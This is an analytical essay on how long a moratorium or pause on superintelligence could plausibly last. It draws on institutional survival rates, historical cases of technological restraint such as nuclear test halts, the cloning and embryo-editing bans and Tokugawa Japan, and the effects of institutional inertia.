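Modern states may well be sturdier or more fragile than earlier ones. If their lifespans are similar, the signatories to a long agreement between several states would change many times. Suppose that ten powers have to keep a moratorium and that each has a half-life of 200 years. On average, one of them would end about every 29 years, or about ten over three centuries. Each time, a new regime would have to decide whether to honour its predecessor's promise, and it might have come to power by rejecting everything that its predecessor stood for.

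### When one body takes over from another

A rule can survive the body that made it. States agreed the Slavery Convention through the League of Nations in 1926. The League dissolved in 1946, but the United Nations took over its duties under the convention, which is still in force. China's civil service examinations ran from around 600 until 1905, although no dynasty of the past two thousand years lasted much more than 300 years. The Mongols dropped the examinations for decades after conquering China but eventually brought them back, and later dynasties kept them because they supplied educated officials.

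Handovers of this kind could make a restraint last much longer than any single agency, but only if nearly all of them succeeded. If a share *r* of endings leads to a successful handover, the rule's hazard rate falls from *h* to *h*(1 − *r*). Of the 218 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as dead, 101 (46%) had a successor or merged with another body. At that rate, a rule whose keepers had a 19-year half-life would have a half-life of about 35 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the rule would need about 98% of handovers to succeed. It would face an average of 36 handovers in that time.

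Security organisations are again at a disadvantage, because they usually end when their members no longer want what they provide. For example, nothing replaced the Warsaw Pact when it dissolved in 1991.

The length of any gap in an institution's work also matters. In 1902, nine countries set up a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs. The First World War cut its funding and made travel difficult, and it soon stopped work. The World Health Organization took over the task after 1948. The world managed without standard drug names in the meantime, but a secret AI programme might need only months to overtake a paused leader, so a similar gap in enforcing a pause would give it more than enough time.

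### Churches, monasteries and universities

A few institutions are already as old as a Long Reflection would need to be. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years. Benedictine monks still follow the rule Benedict wrote in about 530, and scholars were teaching at Oxford by 1096.

These institutions all owned property, so they did not have to ask for money every year. They also all trained new members, often from a young age. Most rulers found them useful or at least harmless. They rewarded people in their own lifetimes with an education, a community or the hope of salvation, which partly meets Herzen's demand that the labourer should get a wage.

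Many long-lasting institutions also existed in several places at once. Lombards, Saracens, an earthquake and Allied bombers each destroyed Benedict's abbey at Monte Cassino, but monks elsewhere kept following his rule, and others later rebuilt the abbey. Being in many places is probably the most important reason religions last, because a religion can survive even if nearly all its congregations lapse. Unfortunately, a ban on superintelligence lacks this protection, since it can fail if even one developer breaks it.

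Jewish dietary law illustrates the difference. Observant Jews have kept it for well over two thousand years, mostly without a state to enforce it, which shows that people can hand down a prohibition for close to a hundred generations. But many other Jews don't keep it, and that doesn't stop observant Jews from doing so.

Old institutions have often changed their aims as well. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, Oxford required its students to accept the doctrines of the Church of England, and many of them became clergymen. It now admits students of any religion or none and spends much of its effort on scientific research. The medieval Church condemned lending money at interest, but as commerce grew, theologians found more and more exceptions, until an ordinary bank loan was no longer a sin. A ban on something profitable may therefore erode even if the institution that imposed it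 survives.

The Carthusians, a monastic order, are a better model. They have lived much the same life of silence and solitude since 1084. But there are only a few hundred of them, they all chose that life, and others who want it can take their place. A worldwide ban would also have to include the people most opposed to it.

Looking only at institutions that survived is also misleading. Henry VIII closed around 800 religious houses in England and Wales in four years, and the French Revolution abolished the country's universities. Scholars founded a university at Northampton in 1261, and Henry III shut it down in 1265. Nobody has a complete list of the failures, so we can't calculate a hazard rate for religions or universities as we can for constitutions. Without that rate, a few very old examples prove little. If people founded 10,000 institutions, each with a 0.7% chance of ending each year,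 about nine would reach 1,000 years by luck.

*What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2012) begins with Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122, the greatest age on record. Her long life is not evidence that smoking prolongs life.

Selection can also make institutions seem to grow safer with age even if none does. Suppose that half the institutions in a group have a constant 5% chance of ending each year, and the other half 0.5%. The average risk starts at 2.75% a year. After fifty years, most of the fragile half have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 0.9%. A similar effect may explain part of the falling risk among constitutions and international organisations, so we can't assume that a new moratorium would become safer as it aged.

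There is some hope, however, because the average constitution is a poor guide to the best institution that people could design. If there were a 10% chance that a carefully built regime would have an annual hazard as low as 0.07%, it would have about a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years, even if it were certain to fail otherwise. But people would have to wait centuries to find out whether they had built a durable one.

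### Lasting by bending

Norway's constitution dates from 1814 and is one of the oldest still in force. Parliament can amend it by a two-thirds vote if an election takes place between the proposal and the decision, and has done so hundreds of times. The original text barred Jews from the country, and parliament removed that clause in 1851. The constitution also remained in force through a union with Sweden and the end of that union, because each time the Norwegians could amend it instead of writing a new one.

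Elkins and colleagues found the same pattern in their data as in Norway. They compared constitutions that were one standard deviation easier to amend than average with others that were one standard deviation harder. In their model, with other factors at typical values, the easier ones had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years and the harder ones 13%. They argue that a leader who runs into a constitutional limit will amend the text if that is easy enough, and will otherwise be tempted to scrap it. Courts that can reinterpret a constitution also help to preserve it, for much the same reason.

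Amendments can keep an agreement in force while removing the rule it was meant to protect, which is a problem for a ban on superintelligence. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got constitutional amendments that let them run for office again. Each constitution survived according to the data, although its original limit on re-election did not. A moratorium could last 300 years and still fail completely if its members amended it whenever someone wanted to build a more powerful system.

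It is also unclear how far the finding applies to treaties. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied 150 international organisations and found that flexible terms, such as exit clauses and amendment procedures, made no difference to survival. Only the size of the secretariat was a significant predictor, and organisations with larger ones were more likely to survive. Debre and Dijkstra accept that powerful states may give large staffs to organisations those states already want to keep, so hiring more people might not save a treaty that its members no longer want. Even so, it seems worrying that the Biological Weapons Convention has only four employees.

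Mexico's experience suggests that a constitution can be flexible and still maintain a firm rule. Its 1917 constitution limits presidents to a single term. Mexicans have amended it hundreds of times, but no president has served a second term under it. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's enormous legitimacy. They argue more generally that a written limit works because it makes clear to everyone what counts as a violation, so people who would not dare to resist a president alone can expect others to resist at the same time. A one-term limit is ideal for this because it is obvious when a president has started a second term.

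A moratorium could likewise fix its central prohibition and leave the details open to amendment. Some details would have to stay open, because members would need to keep lowering any limit on chips as training methods improved. But this also makes violations harder to recognise. Citizens can tell when a president has stayed too long, but few could tell whether a new limit of 8,000 chips was a sensible update or the start of the moratorium's collapse.

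The treaty could let its members tighten the limit by a simple majority and loosen it only by a near-unanimous vote. That would stop them from amending the ban away, but it would bring back the problem with rigid constitutions, because a government that found the limit intolerable and could not realistically hope to change it would have a strong reason to leave.

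## When have people held back from a technology they could build?

Few constitutions or international organisations require people to forgo a useful technology. Some agreements, laws and customs have done so, and seven of them are closer precedents for a pause or a Long Reflection. The shortest lasted seven months and the longest about two centuries.

### Two short halts

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one species into another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and give people cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks. They had no way to punish anyone who refused, but Berg later said everybody had complied.

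The halt ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for the riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their advice into rules for the researchers it funded, and relaxed those rules within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

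These scientists waited seven months. They knew that their rivals were waiting too, and which meeting would decide when they could start again. The later rules were harder to keep. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and all three had just finished large series of tests, so they had plenty of data to analyse. They signed no agreement and admitted no inspectors. Each side used its own instruments to detect explosions and decided for itself what counted as a test. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran dozens of experiments, each releasing less nuclear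 energy than a pound of TNT, which the US government did not count as tests.

Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume nuclear testing, though it did not do so then. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb a few weeks later. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union ended the 34-month halt by beginning a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. It must have prepared them while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

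The treaty that replaced it has held much longer. In 1963 the three countries agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, and none of them has tested there since. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and they carried out hundreds, which let them keep developing weapons without the fallout from open-air tests.

### A ban that one side broke in secret

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs unreliable on a battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. In 1972, governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with no inspectors to enforce it.

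The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

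Ken Alibek, another senior official who left for the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, which people inside a secret programme cannot easily check. An international norm against germ weapons existed throughout, but its supporters could not argue with scientists whose work they didn't know about.

The Americans and the British had given up a weapon they thought they could do without, and they did not rebuild their arsenals even when they suspected the Soviets of cheating.

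### Antarctica and Tokugawa Japan

The governments that run Antarctica spent most of the 1980s negotiating rules that would have allowed mining there. They adopted the rules in 1988, but Australia and France changed their minds the following year, after an oil tanker ran aground in Alaska and environmental groups campaigned against the plan. In 1991 the governments agreed instead to ban mining but allow scientific research on minerals, and nobody has opened a mine there.

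This ban has no end date, though people often say it expires in 2048, so it is a moratorium in Ord's sense rather than a pause. From 2048 any government with a vote can call a conference to review it, but lifting the ban would take a large majority and a new set of binding rules on mining. The drafters also let a dissatisfied country leave if the conference approved a change that then failed to take effect within three years.

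Parties to the Antarctic Treaty may inspect one another's bases, and a mine would be difficult to hide. But companies have so far had little reason to mine there, because the ice is about two kilometres thick on average, ships can reach the coast for only part of the year, and the same minerals can be found more cheaply elsewhere. No one knows whether the mining ban would hold if that changed.

Japan is the longest and most doubtful case. The writer Noel Perrin made it famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them in huge numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country, it restricted gunmaking to a few licensed workshops. According to Perrin, warriors then went back to swords for two centuries.

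Historians have since found that Tokugawa Japan had many guns. David Howell, for example, describes villages where farmers kept them to frighten wild boar and deer away from the crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. But the Japanese largely stopped improving their guns, most likely because the country was at peace from 1638.

The same government closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death. The closure was less complete than its reputation suggests, since the Dutch and the Chinese traded at Nagasaki and several lords dealt with Korea and other neighbours. But the restrictions lasted about 215 years, until American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854. A military government could enforce them while its foreign rivals were weak or far away, but not after those rivals arrived with much better guns.

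### Cloning people

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Many people expected a cloned child to follow. Dozens of countries banned cloning a child, though the United States has never passed a federal ban. The United Nations tried to agree a binding treaty but settled in 2005 for a declaration, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A company founded by a religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered evidence, and nobody has credibly reported one since.

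Cloning techniques have advanced. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a Chinese team produced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Companies clone customers' dogs for tens of thousands of dollars. But cloning still fails most of the time. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and only two monkeys survived from the 79 embryos the Chinese team placed in 21 surrogate mothers.

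### Editing embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Gene therapy, by contrast, treats an existing patient, whose descendants normally don't inherit the changes. Heritable editing became a practical possibility after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

Scientists tried early on to set limits on human gene editing. The organisers of a 2015 international summit, whose conclusions appear in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, said that laboratory research should proceed, including research on embryos. They opposed making edited children until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in favour. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes a softer position in a 2017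 report from the American academies. That report suggested that editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases, and called for neither a ban nor a moratorium.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, trying to disable the CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. According to Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?*, he had laboratory results doctored so that HIV-positive men could take part. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. He told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that the children are healthy, but nobody independent has examined them. Several American scientists had known of his plans and raised no public alarm.

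The norm against editing children therefore did not stop He Jiankui, and fear of criticism did not make his acquaintances speak up. But the norm has largely held since. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and nobody else has announced an edited child in the eight years since. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist who had reviewed He's paper for *Nature* and rejected it, told a panel that he suspects more edited children exist (Creane 2025, *Roundtable Takeaways*).

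In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a five-year moratorium on creating gene-edited children. The NIH supported them, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). The proposal, which UNAM Global reproduces, exempted research that did not transfer an embryo to a uterus. Governments never turned the proposal into a treaty. The moratorium would have expired in March 2024, and more than a year passed before anyone of similar standing proposed another.

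In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They argued that it is unsafe, that hardly anyone needs it, and that the world has not agreed to it. They wanted stronger laws, and to keep money, equipment and materials from scientists who went ahead anyway. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* adds that they would prevent patents on the technology. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force.

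Many countries have their own laws on embryo editing. *To Do or Not To Do* (Nichols, 2025) explains that in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration is not allowed to review applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and researchers cannot get NIH money for this work.

The ten-year moratorium would hardly test the restraint of anyone who accepted the sponsors' view of the science, because it would end before the technology was ready. Bruce Levine, one of the leading signatories, said that nobody would have the tools to make heritable editing safe for at least ten years. Bambi Grilley, a regulatory specialist on the same panel as Urnov, estimated that proving it safe would take about 30 years, including tests on four to seven generations of animals. The bioethicist Kerry Bowman asked Gizmodo what the ten years were for, since he doubted that anyone would spend them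 building agreement.

### Did the 2026 experiments break the moratorium?

In June 2026, two teams reported using base editing on human embryos, a newer method that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Neither team placed an embryo in a uterus.

The first team worked at Columbia University under Dieter Egli. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how they altered two sites in the genome, one connected with cholesterol and the other with fetal haemoglobin. They chose these sites because other researchers had studied them thoroughly in patients' cells. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they examined had the intended change in both copies of the cholesterol gene, 23% in one copy, and 16% in neither. Eight of 25 embryos treated this way reached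 a later stage of development. When the team injected RNA instead, none of 19 did.

The team tested nine embryos for mosaicism and found that seven had cells carrying different versions of the gene. A child who grew from such an embryo might have the edit in some organs but not others, and doctors could not find this out by sampling a few cells.

The second team, at the University of Cambridge, used base editing to switch off a gene called NANOG and found that embryos without it cannot form the cells that become the body. Britain's fertility regulator had licensed the work. The team used embryos, eggs and sperm that IVF patients had donated, and kept the embryos for no more than six and a half days. British law would not have allowed the team to start a pregnancy with the embryos.

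Both experiments stayed within the 2025 moratorium, which is aimed at the use of heritable editing to make children. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that heritable editing is too risky for "clinical use" and asks for stronger legal prohibitions on that use. That November, the sponsors repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* and asked governments to enforce existing bans on editing "for reproductive use".

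But their wording is looser than it was in 2019. The November statement defines heritable editing as the editing of "embryos, gametes, or germline cells", which on its own would cover an embryo in a dish. On the panel Creane describes, Levine suggested that suppliers might refuse to sell chemicals for heritable editing "or related research". Someone could reasonably have believed the sponsors disapproved of laboratory work too.

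Some critics thought the Columbia team had broken an unwritten rule. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, who said a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities. She thinks the work "opens the floodgates". Any such agreement was mainly American, since Chinese researchers had been base editing embryos since 2017.

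Others objected to where the work might lead. Urnov told Zimmer that it gives people who want to improve babies "a how-to manual". Nucleus Genomics, which will support the next stage of Egli's research, screens IVF embryos for disease and examines genes linked to height and intelligence. In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, two bioethicists argue that work like this makes enhancement seem normal, and that scientists who build the tools cannot act as bystanders.

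Egli replied that the first goal of research is knowledge, and that the harm he found in embryos could not be justified without a medical need. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the biologist Paul Knoepfler opposes banning laboratory work like Egli's but wants at least a temporary moratorium on edited children.

The Columbia results were less encouraging when *Nature* published them in September. The June version found no large deletions of DNA after base editing. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the final version found some, though far fewer than CRISPR causes. Egli now said that the technique was not safe for patients and that his findings should discourage anyone from using it on them.

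So far, laboratory work has strengthened the case for waiting. But if later experiments solve the mosaic problem, allowing that research will have made the moratorium much easier to break. The moratorium clearly rules out placing an edited embryo in a uterus, but every step before that can keep improving, much as computer chips could accumulate during a pause on training AI.

Governments can also change the limits they set. South Africa's health research council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists and others objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether the country should ever allow it. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call for a delay of at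 least ten years.

### Have people stopped wanting to?

Ord thinks people who worry about AI tend to miss that people can hold back from a technology because they no longer want it, as with cloning and genetic enhancement. Between about 1880 and 1920, he told Wiblin, intellectuals of every kind took eugenics for granted. They would have expected later generations to redesign their children as soon as they could, and assumed that only inspectors in every laboratory could prevent it. The inspectors were never needed because, Ord says, "we stopped wanting to do it."

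Ord argues that analysts put too much weight on incentives. Men came to share the vote with women partly because they became convinced that it was right, though an economist of the time might have predicted that they would never give away that power. His AI example is research that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning, which today's models write out in ordinary language. He thinks that if researchers came to believe that creating such a technology would make them some of the worst people in history, that might work better than fighting the companies' incentives directly. The same argument could apply to building superintelligence.

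The history of eugenics gives his argument less support than he suggests. Attitudes took decades to change, and the change followed the forced sterilisation of hundreds of thousands of people and the crimes of Nazi Germany. Some people still want genetically better children. Nucleus advertised on the New York subway with the words "have your best baby", and Urnov has described meeting a very wealthy person who wanted to use CRISPR to improve their children. Many parents would probably use a safe method if a clinic offered one. The norm against genetic enhancement is stronger among researchers and doctors than among some of their customers.

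A rival explanation is that restraint lasts when people don't lose much by it. The cases make it possible to compare the two:

| Case | What people gave up | Enforcement | How long it held | What sustained or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The riskiest gene-splicing experiments | Colleagues' disapproval | 7 months | Ended as planned, with safety rules |
| Nuclear tests | Nuclear explosions | Each side's own instruments | 34 months | Soviet tests during the Berlin crisis |
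| Biological weapons | Germ weapons | No inspectors | Since 1975, with Soviet cheating from the start | Doubts about the weapons' value, and nuclear weapons as a substitute |
| Antarctic mining | Oil and minerals | Mutual inspection | 35 years so far | High costs and cheaper supplies elsewhere |
| Tokugawa Japan | Foreign travel, most foreign trade, better guns | Licences and severe punishment | About 215 years | Peace at home; ended by American warships |
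| Human cloning | Cloned children | National laws and disapproval | Almost 30 years so far | Danger to the child, revulsion, little demand |
| Heritable editing | Edited children | National laws, limits on funding, prison for He | 11 years so far, with one known breach | Danger to the child, and safer ways to avoid disease |

In most of the cases in this table, people held back because they had little to gain. The two restraints that a great power broke were on weapons it thought it needed. The restraints that have lasted require people to give up much less. For example, Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, points out that parents who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested, or use donated eggs or sperm. Urnov compares editing with IVF, which doctors have used safely some 15 million times. Heritable editing offers only a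 few couples something they can't get from other methods, such as two people who both have sickle cell disease and so cannot produce an unaffected embryo.

Yet norms help to explain why the gains have stayed small. Breeders accept that cloning a dog will involve failed pregnancies and sick puppies, but doctors won't accept the same for children. So nobody has run the trials that might make human cloning reliable, and hardly anyone wants to use an unreliable method. Editing would also be further along if people had been willing to learn from trials that harmed a few hundred children. A norm can therefore hold back a technology early, by keeping researchers from developing it to the point where people are tempted to use it.

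This is the best version of Ord's argument, and it suggests that a norm would have to take hold while superintelligence is still hard to build. But companies can improve AI by trial and error without causing harm as visible as a botched pregnancy, and each improvement earns them money. These cases also include no example of a norm restraining a government that believed its survival was at stake. The Soviet programme suggests that such a government can recruit thousands of scientists and keep the norm's defenders out of the discussion.

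### Restraint where the gains were large

The research group AI Impacts has looked for harder cases, which it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or harms that would mostly fall on others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three such cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

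Geoengineering means cooling the Earth deliberately, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No government has tried it on a large scale. Opponents have stopped even small outdoor experiments, including one that Harvard scientists planned for years and abandoned in 2024. As with cloning, the benefits remain uncertain for lack of research.

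In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can show much faster whether a vaccine works. Thousands of people volunteered for Covid trials of this kind in 2020, when every month saved could have prevented many deaths. British researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

These examples suggest that people sometimes give up technologies that have value. But the benefits would have gone to the world at large, while the officials who gave permission would have been blamed if a volunteer had died or a monsoon had failed, so refusing was the safe choice for them. The people deciding whether to build more powerful AI have far more reason to say yes, because a company can keep much of the profit and a government may keep the military advantage.

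Nuclear power also differs from superintelligence in that a country opposed to it can act alone. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023 while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and neither decision undid the other. A country that fears superintelligence gains little by abstaining if its neighbour builds it.

AI Impacts also collects only cases in which people held back. These cases show that not every profitable technology is inevitable. We can't use the list to estimate how often people hold back, because nobody has made a matching list of cases in which they went ahead.

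### What the longer-lasting cases share

The most important advantage shared by the restraints that lasted for decades or more was that those able to break them had little to gain or had a good substitute. Neither Antarctic minerals nor cloned children would have given a country power over its rivals. The Tokugawa government could neglect its guns until the 1850s because no rival at home or abroad was strong enough to exploit this.

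The prohibited act was also usually easy to recognise. There is little doubt about what counts as a mine, a foreign voyage or an edited baby. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to apply because it bans weapons but allows vaccines and defensive research, which use much of the same equipment. The Soviet Union used this overlap to hide a weapons programme for almost two decades.

Several restraints could also survive a breach. After He Jiankui's experiment led to the birth of three children, other scientists had time to condemn him and governments had time to tighten their laws. Smuggling did not bring down Japan's Tokugawa shogunate. During the nuclear test moratorium, by contrast, one side's tests gave the other an immediate reason to resume testing. A secret project that produced superintelligence might leave no time to respond.

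Restraint was also easier to maintain when people didn't have to renew it. The Antarctic ban stays in force unless governments agree to lift it, and laws against cloning generally have no expiry date. The 2019 proposal on genome editing had a fixed term, which ended with nothing to replace it. In the following months, national law and their own reluctance, neither of which had a fixed term, kept scientists from making edited children.

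Governments could clearly define what a pause on superintelligence prohibits and set no expiry date, but they could not control how much there is to gain by breaking it or how much damage a single breach would do.

A pause of a few years would be well within the range of these cases, but a Long Reflection would be far longer. The modern restraints are between 11 and 51 years old. Only Japan's lasted for centuries, and it covered one country, under a military government that executed people for leaving. MacAskill's original figure for a Long Reflection, 10,000 years, is more than 46 times as long as Japan's restraint.

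## Does institutional inertia hinder a pause or sustain it?

Institutional inertia is the tendency of institutions to go on as they are when circumstances or goals have changed. It looks like an obstacle to a pause, since governments that take years to agree are unlikely to stop a fast-moving technology in time. But if they did stop it, the same slowness would hinder anyone who wanted to start again. Inertia therefore helps keep in place restraints that nobody has to renew.

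### How early choices harden

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make it harder to change course later. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) explains it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the red share rises from 50% to about 67%. If the urn later holds 500 of each, one more red ball raises the share only to 50.05%. The proportions eventually settle at a level that nobody can predict and that depends mostly on the first few draws.

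Pierson takes four reasons from the economist Brian Arthur for why real choices can behave like this. Starting something new is expensive, people get better at what they already do, they benefit from doing what others do, and they back whichever option they expect to win. Railway gauges, for example, have outlasted the trains first built for them. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another width.

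People also plan their lives around rules they expect to last. A family that buys a house because mortgage interest is tax-deductible will fight to keep the deduction, and after a few decades there are millions of such families.

Pierson argues that changing course is even harder in politics than in business. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its competitors, but a bad ministry has none. Voters often can't tell which policy caused a problem. The downsides of reform usually come at once and the benefits after the next election, which is why President Reagan's budget director didn't want to use political capital in 1981 on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians also make rules hard to change in order to bind opponents who may soon take office.

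One way to do that is to give many parties a veto. If ten governments must all agree to a change, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that the change passes is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If any six of the ten were enough, the chance would be about 97%.

Organisations also employ people who want to keep their jobs. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes the theory that officials who have finished one task will look for another, which is called "infinite goal succession". The American charity now called the March of Dimes, for example, began in 1938 by fighting polio and turned to birth defects once there was a vaccine. Yet 39% of the international organisations she studied had ended, although ideas like these had led many scholars to expect such organisations to last almost forever. Inertia can delay an organisation's end, but it can't save one from a world war or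 a general loss of interest.

### Carrying on without working

Inertia preserves organisations better than it preserves their purposes. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 as functioning, 10% as essentially dead and 38% as zombies, which still existed but achieved very little. Zombies therefore made up roughly two in five of the surviving organisations.

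Gray's explanation is staff quality. Organisations with similar aims compete for the same officials, and those that attract talented people and can set policy with some independence are more likely to stay active. Causation may partly run the other way, since talented people would rather work somewhere that gets things done.

This is a serious problem for a moratorium on superintelligence, because its inspectors would need skills for which AI companies pay far more than any civil service. A strict ban might ease the shortage of inspectors, since those companies would have less work to offer. But if the agency became a zombie anyway, governments might go on trusting inspections that no longer caught violations. A zombie agency can do harm even before a halt, because politicians can cite it as proof that someone is already dealing with the problem.

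### What inertia protects before a halt

At present, inertia mostly helps AI development continue. Companies have hired researchers, won customers and signed contracts for chips and electricity years ahead, and those researchers, customers and suppliers have planned on the work continuing.

Governments are slow to respond even when their own officials are worried. Wiblin observes that some officials expect radical change from AI soon, yet this has almost no effect on what their governments do. He suspects this resistance is partly justified, because nobody wants institutions to change direction at every alarm. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Ord concludes that even if advocates could identify the ideal moment for a moratorium, they would have to call for it well beforehand, because governments might take a year to act.

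International bans can take decades to come into force. In 1996, governments agreed to ban all nuclear test explosions, but the treaty takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it, and several, including the United States and China, still haven't ratified it despite thirty years of effort by its supporters.

Governments can sometimes overcome inertia by ordering everyone to change at the same time. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of the metric system, a switch businesses would have struggled to make on their own because each needed the others to switch too. He thinks this worked because switching was fairly cheap. A pause on AI is partly the same problem, since some developers might gladly stop if their rivals did too. But they would also lose a great deal of money, and a government order would not reduce that loss.

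### A halt that nobody chose

Routine procedures can also nearly halt the spread of a technology without anyone deciding to stop it. In 1990 the United States had 112 working nuclear reactors with a total capacity of about 100 gigawatts. At the end of 2024 it had 94, with about 97 gigawatts. Congress never banned new reactors, and in 2005 it offered tax credits and loan guarantees to companies that built them.

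The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, opened in 1975. No one who applied to it for permission to build a reactor had one running until 2023. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008, received a licence in 2012 and started the first of two new reactors seven years late. The cost of the pair rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The company NuScale spent about $500 million and two million hours of work preparing a 12,000-page application for a smaller design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the commission certified the design in January 2023.

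Each part of the process had a reason. Reviewers ask for more analysis because an accident would be terrible, applicants pay around $300 an hour for the reviewers' time, and officials are not blamed for power stations that are never built. Path dependence also put unusual designs at a disadvantage. Pierson lists the American success of the light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, among the standard examples of a technology that won through an early lead, though critics dispute whether the losers in such cases were better. The navy had chosen light-water reactors for submarines, so manufacturers already knew how to make them when electricity companies began ordering reactors. The commission then wrote its rules around this type, and anyone with a different design had to work out which rules applied.

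Licensing was only one cause of the decline in US reactor construction. Electricity demand grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and the Three Mile Island accident frightened the public in 1979. Electricity companies cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, many of them before the accident. NuScale's first customers withdrew ten months after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved its design, because the price had gone up.

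Advocates of slower AI could therefore get some delay from ordinary licensing, without a treaty or a vote to stop. But licensing would be an unreliable way to hold back superintelligence, because an authority slows only the projects that come before it, and a determined government can speed up its decisions. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications within 18 months, partly to provide electricity for AI.

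### When waiting becomes normal

Once a halt is the default, people begin to invest in it. In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months, against the wishes of the weapons laboratories. President Clinton extended the suspension, and the United States went more than thirty years without another nuclear explosion. The government gave the laboratories supercomputers and a $3.5 billion laser facility for checking old warheads without exploding them, so scientists could build careers on work that didn't require tests. The people who knew how to run an underground test retired, and officials later estimated that preparing one would take two to three years.

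The halt in nuclear testing was easier to keep than a halt on superintelligence would be. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about half of all those in history, so it had less to learn from another test than its rivals did.

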